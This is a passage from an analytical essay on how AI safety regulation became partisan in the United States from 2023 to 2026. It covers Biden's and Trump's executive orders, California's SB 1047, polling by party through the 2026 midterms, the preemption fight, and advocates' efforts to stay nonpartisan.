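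Most voters were not demanding any of this. Fortune (2024) observed that people talked about AI a good deal that summer but did not count it among their main concerns. Fiorina describes roughly the same order of events for other issues, with politicians taking sides before the public does. AI therefore had to be prominent enough to attract a candidate's attention, but did not have to decide many votes.

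Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, but this did not automatically undo every rule that had followed from it. Three days later he signed another order (Federal Register, 2025) directing officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with American "dominance" in AI. They had 60 days to rewrite two memos on how the government bought and used AI, and 180 days to produce a plan.

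### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 addressed catastrophe much more directly than Biden's order did, but the public fight over it split Democrats. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have had to write and follow safety plans, be able to shut down their models, and protect employees who reported dangers. The state could have sued a developer whose negligence led to mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

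Elon Musk, who had endorsed Trump in July, supported the bill. So did the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Its opponents included OpenAI, Google and Meta, many investors, the former Democratic Speaker Nancy Pelosi, and eight other Democratic members of Congress from California. After winning some amendments, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. In September the Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill. He objected that it regulated the largest models even when people used them for harmless things, and ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous.

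The votes in the legislature were a weaker counterexample than the endorsements. The state Senate passed an early version 32–1 in May, so Republicans had not organized against it. By August most of the votes against the bill came from Republicans, though Democrats did the most to kill it.

SB 1047 addressed catastrophic risk and was unusually well known for a state bill. If publicity alone made AI risk partisan, the bill should have divided the parties more clearly. Its opponents were mostly people who expected to pay for it and the members of Congress who represented them, which supports the view that cost creates opposition regardless of publicity. But the party fight may also have been muted because no president backed the bill and Republicans were too weak in California for their leaders to gain much by making it a national cause.

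### The claim that quiet work caused the opposition

Some people in AI safety have since blamed insiders for the Republican reaction to Biden's order. They say advocates took technical proposals to whoever held power, which in 2023 was the Biden administration, and that Republicans turned against a previously fairly neutral issue simply because the administration adopted some of these proposals. If they are right, the norm of keeping a low profile helped cause the split that some people had hoped it would prevent.

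One person who lobbied Congress for AI safety laws argues that advocates should have insisted on sponsors from both parties, which an executive order cannot have. The order only required companies to report dangers, so preventing a catastrophe would have taken further laws. In this person's view, going around Congress made those laws harder to pass.

Insiders certainly had some influence. AI ethics critics of the movement pointed to an October 2023 Politico article about a network of AI advisers in Washington paid by a group that Open Philanthropy backed. Two months later, Politico reported that researchers at RAND, a think tank that had also received money from Open Philanthropy, had helped draft parts of the order. The 10^26 threshold and the reports on dangerous capabilities look much more like the work of AI safety people than of civil rights groups.

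The AI safety movement may have worked quietly for reasons other than fear of a party split. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes an earlier belief that a small group of clever people could save the world without much outside help, and a fear that attention would set off a race to build superintelligence. The fear of a race had some basis, since Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* helped inspire the founding of OpenAI.

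The claim is wrong to credit the order to quiet work alone. Biden signed it almost a year after ChatGPT appeared and seven months after a letter about AI made headlines around the world. His administration had already published a blueprint for an AI bill of rights in October 2022, and would probably have issued some order on AI even if no AI safety advocate had entered the White House. AI ethics people and civil rights groups, who had never avoided publicity, had also campaigned for the parts that Republicans called left-wing.

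The timing does support the second half of the claim, that the order provoked the opposition. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that support for regulation had risen between 2022 and 2023 among the local Republican officials surveyed. Within two months of the order, the leading Republican candidate for president had promised to cancel it.

But Republicans already had reasons to dislike much of the order. Among the same local officials, Republicans were less supportive than Democrats of specific policies on unemployment, fairness and safety. So the order gave Republican politicians a common target but did not create their underlying preferences.

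People had sensible reasons to favour the order. Congress seemed unlikely to pass anything significant, and some supporters thought AI was advancing too fast to wait. The order also made companies' safety tests a normal subject of government policy. A company that must report a dangerous test result has some incentive to fix the problem first, even if the law doesn't require it to fix anything.

The order encouraged one writer on the EA Forum to prefer careful policy work to public campaigning. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* argued that governments would probably introduce substantial AI regulation anyway, so effective altruists should try to make it thoughtful and well targeted. This advice was reasonable if the regulation was going to last, but it did not account for an election in which one candidate had promised to revoke the order, the main American example of such regulation.

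### What Republican critics objected to

The first complaint was about censorship. In Iowa, Trump connected the order with the use of AI to suppress speech, although its reporting duties for large models had nothing to do with speech. The suspicion predated the order, as the remark about ChatGPT's political bias in the *Catching the Eye of Sauron* discussion shows. Conservatives had been using chatbots for months and disliked some of the answers. Mass attention did shape the Republican position in this respect, because few people would have cared about the politics of a chatbot they had never used.

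Biden's language about equity made it easier to treat safety rules as a cover for liberal ideas. In his January 2025 order, Trump demanded AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The objection was therefore partly to the bias rules, and advocates might have avoided it by keeping catastrophic risk in a separate document.

They could not have avoided the complaint about regulation that way. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) condemned the old order for "onerous and unnecessary government control" and for requirements that would stifle private companies. Most of the old order instructed government agencies. Its main direct requirement for AI developers was to report on powerful models and their safety tests, so an attack on burdens for companies was partly an attack on the order's AI safety provisions. Some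 conservatives also called the reporting requirement an abuse of the Defense Production Act.

Other critics were more worried about China or about presidential power. The Washington Examiner reported fears that strict rules would make the United States lose its lead over rivals. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, called the platform's promise an "unsurprising backlash" to Biden's attempt to act alone. R Street's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters* reprinted his comment that the White House "should not have tried to make AI laws by executive decree". His objection is coherent, but it was probably not the party's main one, since Trump replaced Biden's order with another executive order and boasted of the two he had signed in 2019 and 2020.

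Republicans, mainly those who followed AI policy closely, also criticized the links between effective altruist donors and officials. In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked the attorney general to look into whether GovAI, by then an independent British organization, was trying to influence American policy without registering as a foreign agent. Neither Trump's rally promise nor the platform mentions effective altruists or their money. Statements of a few sentences for a general audience probably would not have included them, so the omission does not prove that party insiders were indifferent.

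None of these official statements discusses whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The lobbyist who wanted sponsors from both parties found that Republican congressional staff, even in 2025, were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were waiting to learn the Trump administration's position. We would expect this if the party had rejected Biden's policy without deciding what it thought of AI risk. However, a legislator who accepts the danger but opposes every rule that might reduce it will vote the same way as one who thinks the danger is imaginary.

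Money may also have influenced the Republican position. Fortune noted that Trump's running mate, JD Vance, had ties to people in Silicon Valley who wanted to limit AI regulation. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm opposed SB 1047, announced their support for Trump in July 2024. This resembles the LessWrong prediction that people who stood to lose from safeguards would join an existing party. But Trump had already promised the repeal by then, so the investors' support cannot have been its original cause.

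### Whether any president's order would have done the same

Lee found that a president's support for a policy tends to divide the parties whatever the subject, which is a problem for anyone who blames the insiders. If Republicans would have attacked any AI order from Biden, they would have opposed the same order just as much after a loud public campaign. The mistake would then have been relying on a president of one party, and doing it quietly would have made little difference.

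The way Trump revoked the order gives this reply some support. A note in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* identifies the revoking provision as section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, which would make it the 59th item on a list that started at 2(a). The list cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and other actions, on subjects from immigration to the climate, and many had no connection with AI safety people or their donors.

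But presidents do not always revoke their predecessors' AI orders. Biden left Trump's orders of 2019 and 2020 in force. The first promoted AI research and American leadership, and the second guided federal agencies in their own use of AI. Neither imposed comparable duties on AI companies or included contested language about race. A president's name on an AI policy was therefore not enough to make the other party cancel it, at least when the policy was little known and imposed few burdens.

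If Biden's order had only required reports on the most dangerous models, Republicans could not easily have called it left-wing, but a Democrat would still have been regulating an industry that many of them wanted to leave alone. Trump might have cancelled it along with Biden's other orders, or he might not have bothered to promise its repeal at rallies. An equivalent law with Republican sponsors would have been safer, because a new president could not have revoked it on his first day.

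Voters seem to have reacted more to the change of power than to Biden's order. *Support for AI Development* (2024), a project that surveys Americans automatically every day, found that Republicans' average support for developing AI rose above Democrats' in December 2024 and stayed there. That was more than a year after the order and one month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. The project suggests that people may be more willing to support a powerful new technology when their own party controls the federal government. If so, the gap could close or reverse after the next election, even if neither party's supporters learn anything new about AI.

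## How far AI divided the parties by late 2026

By the midterm elections of November 2026, Democratic and Republican voters gave similar answers about whether AI was worrying and whether it needed rules. They differed more over whether they trusted the government and AI companies to handle it, and on those questions the party that had been more trusting in 2024 was now the less trusting one. Politicians did not divide neatly by party. In the main fight in Washington, over preemption (federal law or action that overrides state laws), President Trump faced opposition from Democrats and some Republicans.

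### The polls and their sponsors

The longest record of worry about AI comes from Pew, whose surveys ask whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both (Pew Research Center, 2026). Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* compares answers from 2024 and February 2026 about confidence in the government and in companies. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 citizens in early 2026 for *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*.

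Other polls have sponsors with political leanings or policy goals. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2026) reports a survey of 1,002 registered voters that a Democratic and a Republican firm ran together, which should limit any slant. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) presents a survey of 1,000 registered voters for Navigator, a project of Democratic-aligned pollsters. *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Cawley, 2026) describes a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for the kind of rules it asks about. The institute's *New Polling* gives the group's purpose as educating policymakers and the public about the need for oversight of catastrophic risks from superintelligence.

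Two more surveys cover narrower subjects. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified to Go Against the AI*, describes a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults that asked about human extinction. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, by survey researchers, draws on their own poll of 1,000 adults about AI data centers.

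| Survey date | Answer that the table counts | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 46% | 59% | Republicans by 13 | Anderson and Bishop |
| June 2025 | Same | 51% | 50% | Democrats by 1 | Anderson and Bishop |
| 2024 | Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 54% | 70% | Republicans by 16 | Pew Research Center |
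| February 2026 | Same | 74% | 61% | Democrats by 13 | Pew Research Center |
| 2024 | Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 60% | Republicans by 1 | Pew Research Center |
| February 2026 | Same | 65% | 53% | Democrats by 12 | Pew Research Center |
| December 2025 | There should be more regulation to limit AI's potential harm to society | 63% | 59% | Democrats by 4 | Russell and colleagues |
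| February–March 2026 | The government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | Democrats by 24 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| May 2026 | Rules should put the public interest before innovation | 83% | 77% | Democrats by 6 | Balara |
| June 2026 | AI needs regulatory guardrails | 82% | 77% | Democrats by 5 | Cawley |
| June 2026 | Don't build it until it is controllable | 84% | 83% | Democrats by 1 | Cawley |
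| September 2026 | Would stop work on AI after seeing signs that it could destroy humanity | 66% | 55% | Democrats by 11 | Wilkins |
| February–March 2026 | Worried about losing a job or hours to AI (employed people only) | 50% | 32% | Democrats by 18 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| August 2026 | Opposes building data centers in their community | 76% | 52% | Democrats by 24 | Talking Points Memo |

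Most of these polls count people who lean towards a party as members of it. The margins of error for each party are larger than for the whole sample, so gaps of one to six points may not be real.

### Worry about AI

In 2021, 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, and the share of Republicans was about 15 points higher, according to Tech Brew (2025). The gap then closed because Democrats became more worried and Republicans, after 2023, became less worried. The parties may therefore have been nearly tied in June 2025 because their levels of concern were moving in opposite directions and happened to cross, rather than because they had settled on a shared view.

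A flat national total doesn't show whether opinions stayed the same or the parties moved in opposite directions. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, the share of all adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since, including in June 2026. Between 2023 and 2025, Republicans became less concerned roughly as fast as Democrats became more concerned.

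Some polls suggest that the parties' views of AI kept shifting. In December 2025, Russell and colleagues found that Republicans with a favourable view of AI outnumbered those with an unfavourable view by 17 points, compared with two points among Democrats. Axios reported that in the 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100, a ranking of the reputations of well-known companies, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year. Neither result directly measures concern, because people can like AI and still worry about it. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and concluded that AI was "not a polarized issue", although the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

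Inexperience is not a good explanation for Democrats' cooler view of AI. In their working paper *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) find that 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used AI at work at least weekly in the last quarter of 2025. Russell and colleagues found that, across the population, frequent users liked AI more than other people did.

Axios suggests that Democrats' growing scepticism partly reflects young people's fear that AI will take entry-level work, since young voters lean left. In the Harris poll, 42% of Generation Z expected AI to hurt job opportunities and wages for people like them, against 33% of millennials. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) also reports growing concern among the young. However, Balara found that voters under 30 were less likely than those over 65 to call AI regulation urgent (69% against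 84%). So age might help explain why Democrats worry about jobs, but it can't easily explain why they are keener on regulation.

### Support for rules

Majorities in both parties wanted more regulation whenever these polls asked about it, but the gap between the parties varied a lot with the wording. The parties differed by four points when Russell and colleagues asked whether there should be more regulation, and by 24 points a few months later when the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had done too little.

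Republicans gave fairly similar answers to the two questions (59% and 53%), while Democrats' agreement was 14 points higher on the second. Democrats may have become keener on regulation over the winter. But "the government" in early 2026 was largely Trump's, and I would expect Democrats to be willing to say it had fallen short on any subject.

In another question, the Annenberg pollsters asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight. On immigration, inflation and the economy, the gaps were 75 or 76 points. The gaps were large in every area because people were mostly answering a question about Trump. In both parties, 22% thought Harris would have handled AI about the same as Trump, compared with 6% or 7% on immigration.

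The AI Policy Institute's results call for more caution because few people object to "guardrails". In its early 2026 polls of battleground states and districts, 81% preferred guardrails and no more than 8% preferred no regulation. Hardly anyone in Congress argues for no regulation, so we can learn little from this choice about how strict voters want the rules to be. Still, the Fox News poll, which used a different question and pollsters from both parties, found almost the same small party gap. The institute's sponsorship may have raised support in its polls, but it probably did not create the agreement between the parties.

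The institute's polls suggest that the word "government" widens the gap between the parties. In June 2026, 72% of each party supported mandatory safety tests before release. In the institute's poll covered by USA Today, support for a formal government review of the most advanced models before release was 12 points lower among Republicans than among Democrats. Both policies would delay a dangerous model, but only the second description puts officials in charge of the decision. The polls also differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

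Voters divided more clearly over working with other countries. In the Fox News poll, about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. This could matter a good deal for AI risk, since a treaty to limit dangerous systems would need that coordination. In June 2026, 43% of Democrats but only 30% of Republicans told Pew Research Center (2026) that China's AI was more advanced than America's, so that belief does not explain why Republicans preferred to act independently.

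### Trust in the government and in companies

Republicans were the more sceptical party in 2024, when Biden was president, but Democrats were more sceptical by early 2026, after the White House had changed hands. Support for AI development had also shifted with the presidency, so this gap in trust could reverse again after 2028.

Trust was still low despite the reversal. Even in February 2026, with their own party in power, 61% of Republicans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 53% had little or no confidence in AI companies. A Republican politician who wanted to regulate those companies would have had many sympathetic voters.

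Attitudes to particular companies moved in the same direction. In the Axios Harris poll, OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. These are points on a reputation scale, so they are not directly comparable with the other party gaps, which are in percentages of voters. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X, among others. John Gerzema, who runs the Harris Poll, said that big technology companies had appealed more to the left for a decade, but AI companies had now shifted to the right.

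Anthropic was the exception, with a gap of one point. Earlier in 2026 it had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Republican voters do not seem to have simply copied the administration's opinion of the company, perhaps because few had heard of the dispute or because they did not mind a company refusing to help the government spy on Americans. Either way, a company could quarrel publicly with a Republican president over safeguards and still have almost the same reputation in both parties.

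### Catastrophe, jobs and data centers

The few polls that separate AI risk from other objections to AI show small or moderate party gaps. One example is the question about controllability in the table. The AI Policy Institute also found that 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans wanted Congress to address the loss of control over AI, and that 88% and 83% wanted a guaranteed off switch. But an off switch is easy to support, and none of these questions included a tradeoff, such as slower economic growth or a Chinese lead.

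In September 2026, Politico asked people to imagine that they were developing AI and saw signs that it could destroy humanity. They could carry on, or stop and hope that other laboratories would see the same signs and stop too. Overall, 62% said they would stop, with an 11-point gap between the parties. The gap might reflect different views of the danger or different views of competitors. Someone who takes extinction seriously could still decide to carry on because a less careful laboratory would otherwise get there first.

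The gap on jobs was wider, at 18 points among employed people in the Annenberg survey. The Axios Harris poll found a smaller gap, with 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expecting AI to harm their career opportunities and wages. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) summarizes a *Public Opinion Quarterly* study's finding that beliefs about AI's economic effects tend to follow existing political divides in North America, which politicians could easily exploit. Parties have long argued about wages and redistribution, far more than about extinction, so voters already have opinions to apply to AI's economic effects.

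Data centers quickly became the most visible AI issue of 2026. In December 2025, most people had heard little or nothing about them. Russell and colleagues found that 36% would support one in their community, 32% would oppose it and 32% were unsure. Among Republicans, support exceeded opposition by 15 points. By August 2026, 52% of Republicans opposed local data centers, even though Trump strongly supported building them and said that people who wanted to live in "squalor" should not have one.

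This fits poorly with the idea that voters take their positions from their party's leaders. Many Republicans opposed data centers even though a president most of them liked had loudly and repeatedly supported them. His support may still have had some effect, because Democrats were 24 points more likely than Republicans to oppose data centers. But people seem to need less guidance when they can imagine the noise, the water use and the electricity bill. AI risk is less concrete, so voters may rely more on their leaders.

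Opposition to data centers is also a poor measure of worry about AI itself, because most opponents gave reasons that could apply equally to a chemical plant. When the researchers asked people to give reasons in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry, and a few of those wanted AI to be "proven safe" first.

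### What the exit polls found

On 3 November 2026, opponents of data center development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, counts 27 measures against data centers that passed and 13 proposals to help them that failed. The exception was a North Dakota town where voters rejected a review requirement. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes. That is good evidence that the backlash was not confined to one party, although the towns that held such votes were presumably those where people already felt strongly.

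Pollsters got very different answers about how much AI and data centers affected the elections for Congress. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23% of voters in an NBC News exit poll called data centers "crucial" to their choice and another 33% called them a major factor. But Brent Buchanan, whose Republican firm Cygnal also polled voters after the election, said AI came last among the things that drove their vote, at 1%. Voters can call many issues important when asked about each one, but if asked which mattered most, they will probably choose the cost of living over a data center that hasn't been built yet.

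CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that most opponents of local data centers voted for Democrats. This is weak evidence that voters were dividing by party over data centers, because the result was hard to avoid in a year when Democrats did well and about three-quarters of voters opposed a local data center. The same exit poll found that most Republicans also opposed one and still voted for Republicans. The August survey is somewhat better evidence, because opponents were more likely to plan to vote Democratic even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But it doesn't show whether data centers won votes for Democrats or whether people who already preferred a Democrat adopted the candidate's views.

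Democrats seem to have improved their standing with voters on AI. In December 2025, 23% of voters trusted Democrats more on AI and 25% trusted Republicans more, while most of the rest trusted neither or did not know. After the election, NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reported that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters. That figure deserves some suspicion because it comes from an exit poll publicized by Climate Power, a campaign group, and it concerns data centers rather than AI in general. Still, an advantage of that size would give Democratic politicians a reason to make the subject more partisan.

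### Why the polls seem to disagree

Democrats and Republicans can worry equally about AI and want similar safeguards while disagreeing about who should be in charge of them. A Republican who wants safety tests may think that Trump has the industry under control, while a Democrat who wants the same tests may think that Trump does what the industry wants. They would agree about guardrails but disagree about OpenAI or the government.

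This also helps reconcile the polls with Noemi Dreksler and colleagues, who reported growing party divides over AI in 2025. By then, the party gap on worry in Pew's polls had nearly vanished because Democrats were becoming more worried and Republicans less. If those trends continued, a new gap would open, with Democrats the more worried party. That gap would have shown up earlier in questions about trust in companies or enthusiasm for developing AI than in questions about worry.

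Voters were still less divided over AI than over climate change. The parties were 56 points apart on whether the federal government should do more about climate change. The nearest equivalent for AI is the 24-point gap Annenberg found, and there a majority of Republicans were on the same side as the Democrats. But the gaps on climate change were once this small too.

### Preemption and Republican dissent

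The clearest vote on AI in Congress came in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026). The House had already passed the bill with the ban in it and without any Democratic votes, but its members were also voting on taxes and spending, while senators voted on the ban separately.

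The vote is weaker evidence of agreement about AI than it appears from the count. A senator could oppose the ban on state AI regulation out of concern about extinction or children's use of chatbots, or simply because states should make their own laws. Opposing the ban did not mean that senators agreed on any federal regulation.

In December 2025 Trump tried to achieve some of the effect of preemption without Congress. He signed an executive order that threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with AI laws his administration considered "onerous". The next president can revoke it, as Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

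Some prominent Republicans disagreed with the White House about AI. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri wrote a bill with a Democrat to make AI companies liable for harm. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida and some Republican legislators in Utah defended their states' right to regulate AI. Steve Bannon, formerly Trump's chief strategist, was as suspicious of the AI industry as Bernie Sanders was. Blair Levin, who had worked on telecommunications policy for Democratic administrations, thought DeSantis or Hawley might run for president against Vice President Vance in 2028 on an anti-AI platform.

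Joel Thayer, who runs a technology policy group, compared this overlap to antitrust policy. Both parties decided that technology markets were too concentrated, although conservatives complained mainly about censorship and liberals about monopoly. A coalition like that can hold together without a shared philosophy, but it may struggle to write a law because people who agree that a company is too powerful may want different remedies.

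Thayer also complained that the fight over the ban had made even narrow preemption proposals suspect. Opponents called them "a gift to big tech" before anyone seriously discussed what they would do. In this case publicity made safeguards harder to remove, whereas people who feared publicity before 2023 had worried that it would make them harder to pass.

### Joint bills and Democratic candidates

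Two bills in Congress had sponsors from both parties. One of them, the AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products, so that people harmed by them could sue under product liability law. Persily thinks existing liability law could deal with some specific harms but would be inadequate for existential risk. Stronger liability law would probably be inadequate for it too, since nobody can sue after a catastrophe that kills everyone, though the prospect of lawsuits over smaller accidents might make companies more careful.

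The FRONTIER Act addresses AI risk more directly. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House. It would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits and report incidents, with lighter duties for smaller ones. Its sponsors present it as a single national standard that would preempt differing state rules. Evan Swarztrauber, a former adviser to a Republican chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, thought broad preemption was politically hopeless but preemption limited to safety testing might pass.

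Joint sponsorship is encouraging, but legislators risk little by it until their parties have to vote. Wilkins argues that politicians in both parties were afraid to oppose the AI industry, even though their voters wanted them to. If so, some of the lack of partisan conflict in Congress came from a shared reluctance to act rather than shared support for safeguards.

The White House preferred voluntary agreements to laws, and in September 2026 it concluded one with leading AI companies. No legislator had to vote on the agreement, so it provides little evidence of how the parties would vote on binding rules. But it suggests that a Republican president who opposed regulation still found it useful to appear concerned about safety.

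Among candidates for Congress, the strongest supporters of safeguards were mostly Democrats. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) named four candidates as possible members of a vocal AI safety group, all of them Democrats. Abdul El-Sayed, who was running for the Senate in Michigan, wanted a new cabinet-level agency for AI and a ban on superintelligence. The other three were Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047; Manny Rutinel, who had sponsored a broad AI law in Colorado; and Matt Little, who wanted a national ban on building data centers.

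Some proposals on the left also tied safety to causes that few Republicans could support. A Sanders bill would have stopped construction of AI infrastructure until the government could require reviews of AI products. It would also have given the public half of the largest AI companies. A Republican who liked the reviews would have had to accept partial nationalization to get them. In Jacobson and colleagues' terms, the partisan trigger was the policy tool rather than the problem it addressed.

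### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress, *Shifting demographics helped Democrats win big* reported the day after the election (Quarshie, 2026). Before the election, Swarztrauber had predicted that a Democratic win big enough to flip the Senate could push Republicans towards tougher AI bills, while a narrow Republican loss would let them claim that voters accepted their light approach to AI. Democrats did flip the Senate, but the new Congress does not meet until January 2027, so it is too early to tell whether he was right.

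The first signs after the election were mixed. Days later, Trump threatened to penalize American companies that built data centers abroad, so he was still enthusiastic about building them at home. Some Republicans had changed their position before the election. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had welcomed data centers, froze new connections to the state's grid in August, after requests reached more than five times the grid's record peak demand, but he still lost. Other Republicans could conclude that he changed his position too late, or that changing it was pointless.

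Levin expected a standoff over preemption whatever the election result, because Democrats would refuse to pass a bill that broadly overrode state laws and Trump was unlikely to sign one that left them in place. Before 2023, people feared that this kind of deadlock would prevent safeguards from ever existing. But by 2026 several states had passed AI laws, and a deadlock in Congress leaves those laws in force. It still prevents a national licensing system or anything else that only Congress can create.

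Democrats can benefit from anger about AI without agreeing on what to do about it, and they have their own reasons to hesitate. Levin predicted that the AI investment boom would eventually collapse, and that if Democrats had just passed a law, people would blame them for the losses whatever the true cause. Andrew Mamo, who had advised Democratic campaigns, warned against treating opposition to data centers as a national mandate, because some parts of the country want the investment.

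### Other countries

Outside the United States, people on the left and right do not seem to differ much over AI regulation. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. People in all seven countries supported regulation on average. Support was higher among people who were older, better educated or richer, and among those who saw AI as a high risk, but political ideology made no significant difference.

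The researchers also ran an experiment in which people chose between pairs of invented policies. They varied whether the policies put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether rules were national or international. A policy that put safety first was 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than one that put innovation first, an effect about four times as large as the other two. Left-right ideology did not change these preferences either.

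The study has two limits as evidence about American parties. Its main analysis of ideology combines all seven countries, and only 2,012 of the participants were American, so a divide among Americans could disappear in the average. Ideology also differs from party, since an American can be moderate on most issues and still follow a Republican president's lead on AI.

Americans as a whole had no clear preference between national and international regulation, but an average can hide a partisan divide. The Fox News poll a few months later found a similarly even split, 51% to 49%, with Democrats and Republicans leaning in opposite directions. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who favour international cooperation in general also wanted international rules for AI, and support for such cooperation already differs by party in the United States.

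The experiment covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, but not catastrophic risk. It also measured the views of the public, not of politicians, and on other issues American politicians divided before the public did. Even so, its results make it less likely that AI regulation inherently divides the left from the right. If Americans become divided over AI as they are over climate change, their parties and presidents will probably be a bigger cause than the technology.

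## How advocates tried to keep AI risk nonpartisan

By 2025, people who wanted safeguards against AI risk were publishing popular books, sponsoring YouTube videos and speaking at political conferences. They still feared that the issue would divide the parties, but this fear no longer kept them out of public debate. It now influenced how they spoke, which messengers they looked for, which allies they kept at a distance and, in 2026, how they spent money on elections.

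### Keeping to one subject

The online essay *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* asks readers to imagine an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She goes on television, testifies before Congress and, between appearances, often posts her opinions about zoning. Even if she is right about zoning, people will wonder how seriously she takes the asteroid and will start to treat her warning as one more political cause. The essay accuses leading AI safety figures of doing the same when they post on social media about housing policy, foreign affairs and campus culture.

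The essay accepts that AI safety advocates have to engage in politics, because they want governments to regulate computing power, make rich companies liable for harm and sign treaties with rivals. It calls these demands "load-bearing politics" and everything else "hobby politics". When an advocate voices a hobby opinion, both the advocate and the whole movement lose some credibility with listeners who disagree.

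According to the essay, climate activists had a universal message about saving the planet for our children, but they also took positions on every other fashionable cause. Industries that stood to lose from climate policy had spent years presenting it as a left-wing project, and the activists seemed to confirm this. That probably gives activists too much of the blame. Republican scepticism followed the messages of Democratic politicians in the news, and restraint by activists would not have stopped Obama from backing a climate bill, though advocates can at least control their own posts.

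A former physicist at ControlAI, a British non-profit that wants a ban on superintelligence, has similarly advised AI experts to stay out of unrelated controversies. The physicist distinguishes influencers, whose audiences care about them as people, from professionals, whose audiences care about their expertise. In an invented example, an AI expert has followers on both sides of a scandal over a species of Alpine worm, and he posts an attack on the worms. He loses some pro-worm followers and changes hardly anyone's mind about worms. Later, when he wants to talk to pro-worm politicians about AI, the AI companies can tell them to ignore him and his colleagues.

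If an interviewer asks about the worms, the expert should say they are outside his field. Some questions about AI do overlap with political disputes, such as whether a ban on superintelligence would hurt Europe's economy. For these, the recommended answer is to describe the main positions fairly and then explain where AI risk comes in.

A public conversation between Senator Bernie Sanders and Geoffrey Hinton also provides a real example of the advice. To illustrate how dangerous persuasion can be, Hinton remarked that someone who wants to invade the Capitol only has to talk to people. Sanders presumably agreed with the dig at Trump, but after a long pause he changed the subject. He had invited Hinton as a scientist, and Hinton was less useful to him when making a Democratic talking point.

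Several readers doubted that this kind of discipline works. One argued that audiences are good at guessing an expert's politics and that supposedly neutral experts have lost much of their influence since COVID-19. Another pointed out that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had attacked effective altruism by name, during the government's dispute with Anthropic, about an hour before the advice appeared online. The ControlAI employee replied that the administration could call Anthropic "woke" because experts had strayed into partisan politics. But the dispute was about safeguards on Anthropic's own product, so even a company that keeps strictly to AI can end up in a fight with an administration.

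It is also hard to say what counts as a second cause. One reader of the asteroid essay expected AI to produce a dictatorship before it killed anyone, so for that reader opposing concentrated power was part of the mission. Another noted that many AI safety people think their various causes all stem from society's failure to coordinate.

ControlAI pays video creators to spread its warnings, in addition to using its own experts. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the videos on its YouTube channel had received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single video it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million. An episode of the popular programme *SciShow* that it sponsored got 1.8 million. These creators' audiences already trusted them on other subjects, so many viewers would have heard the warning from someone other than an AI safety campaigner.

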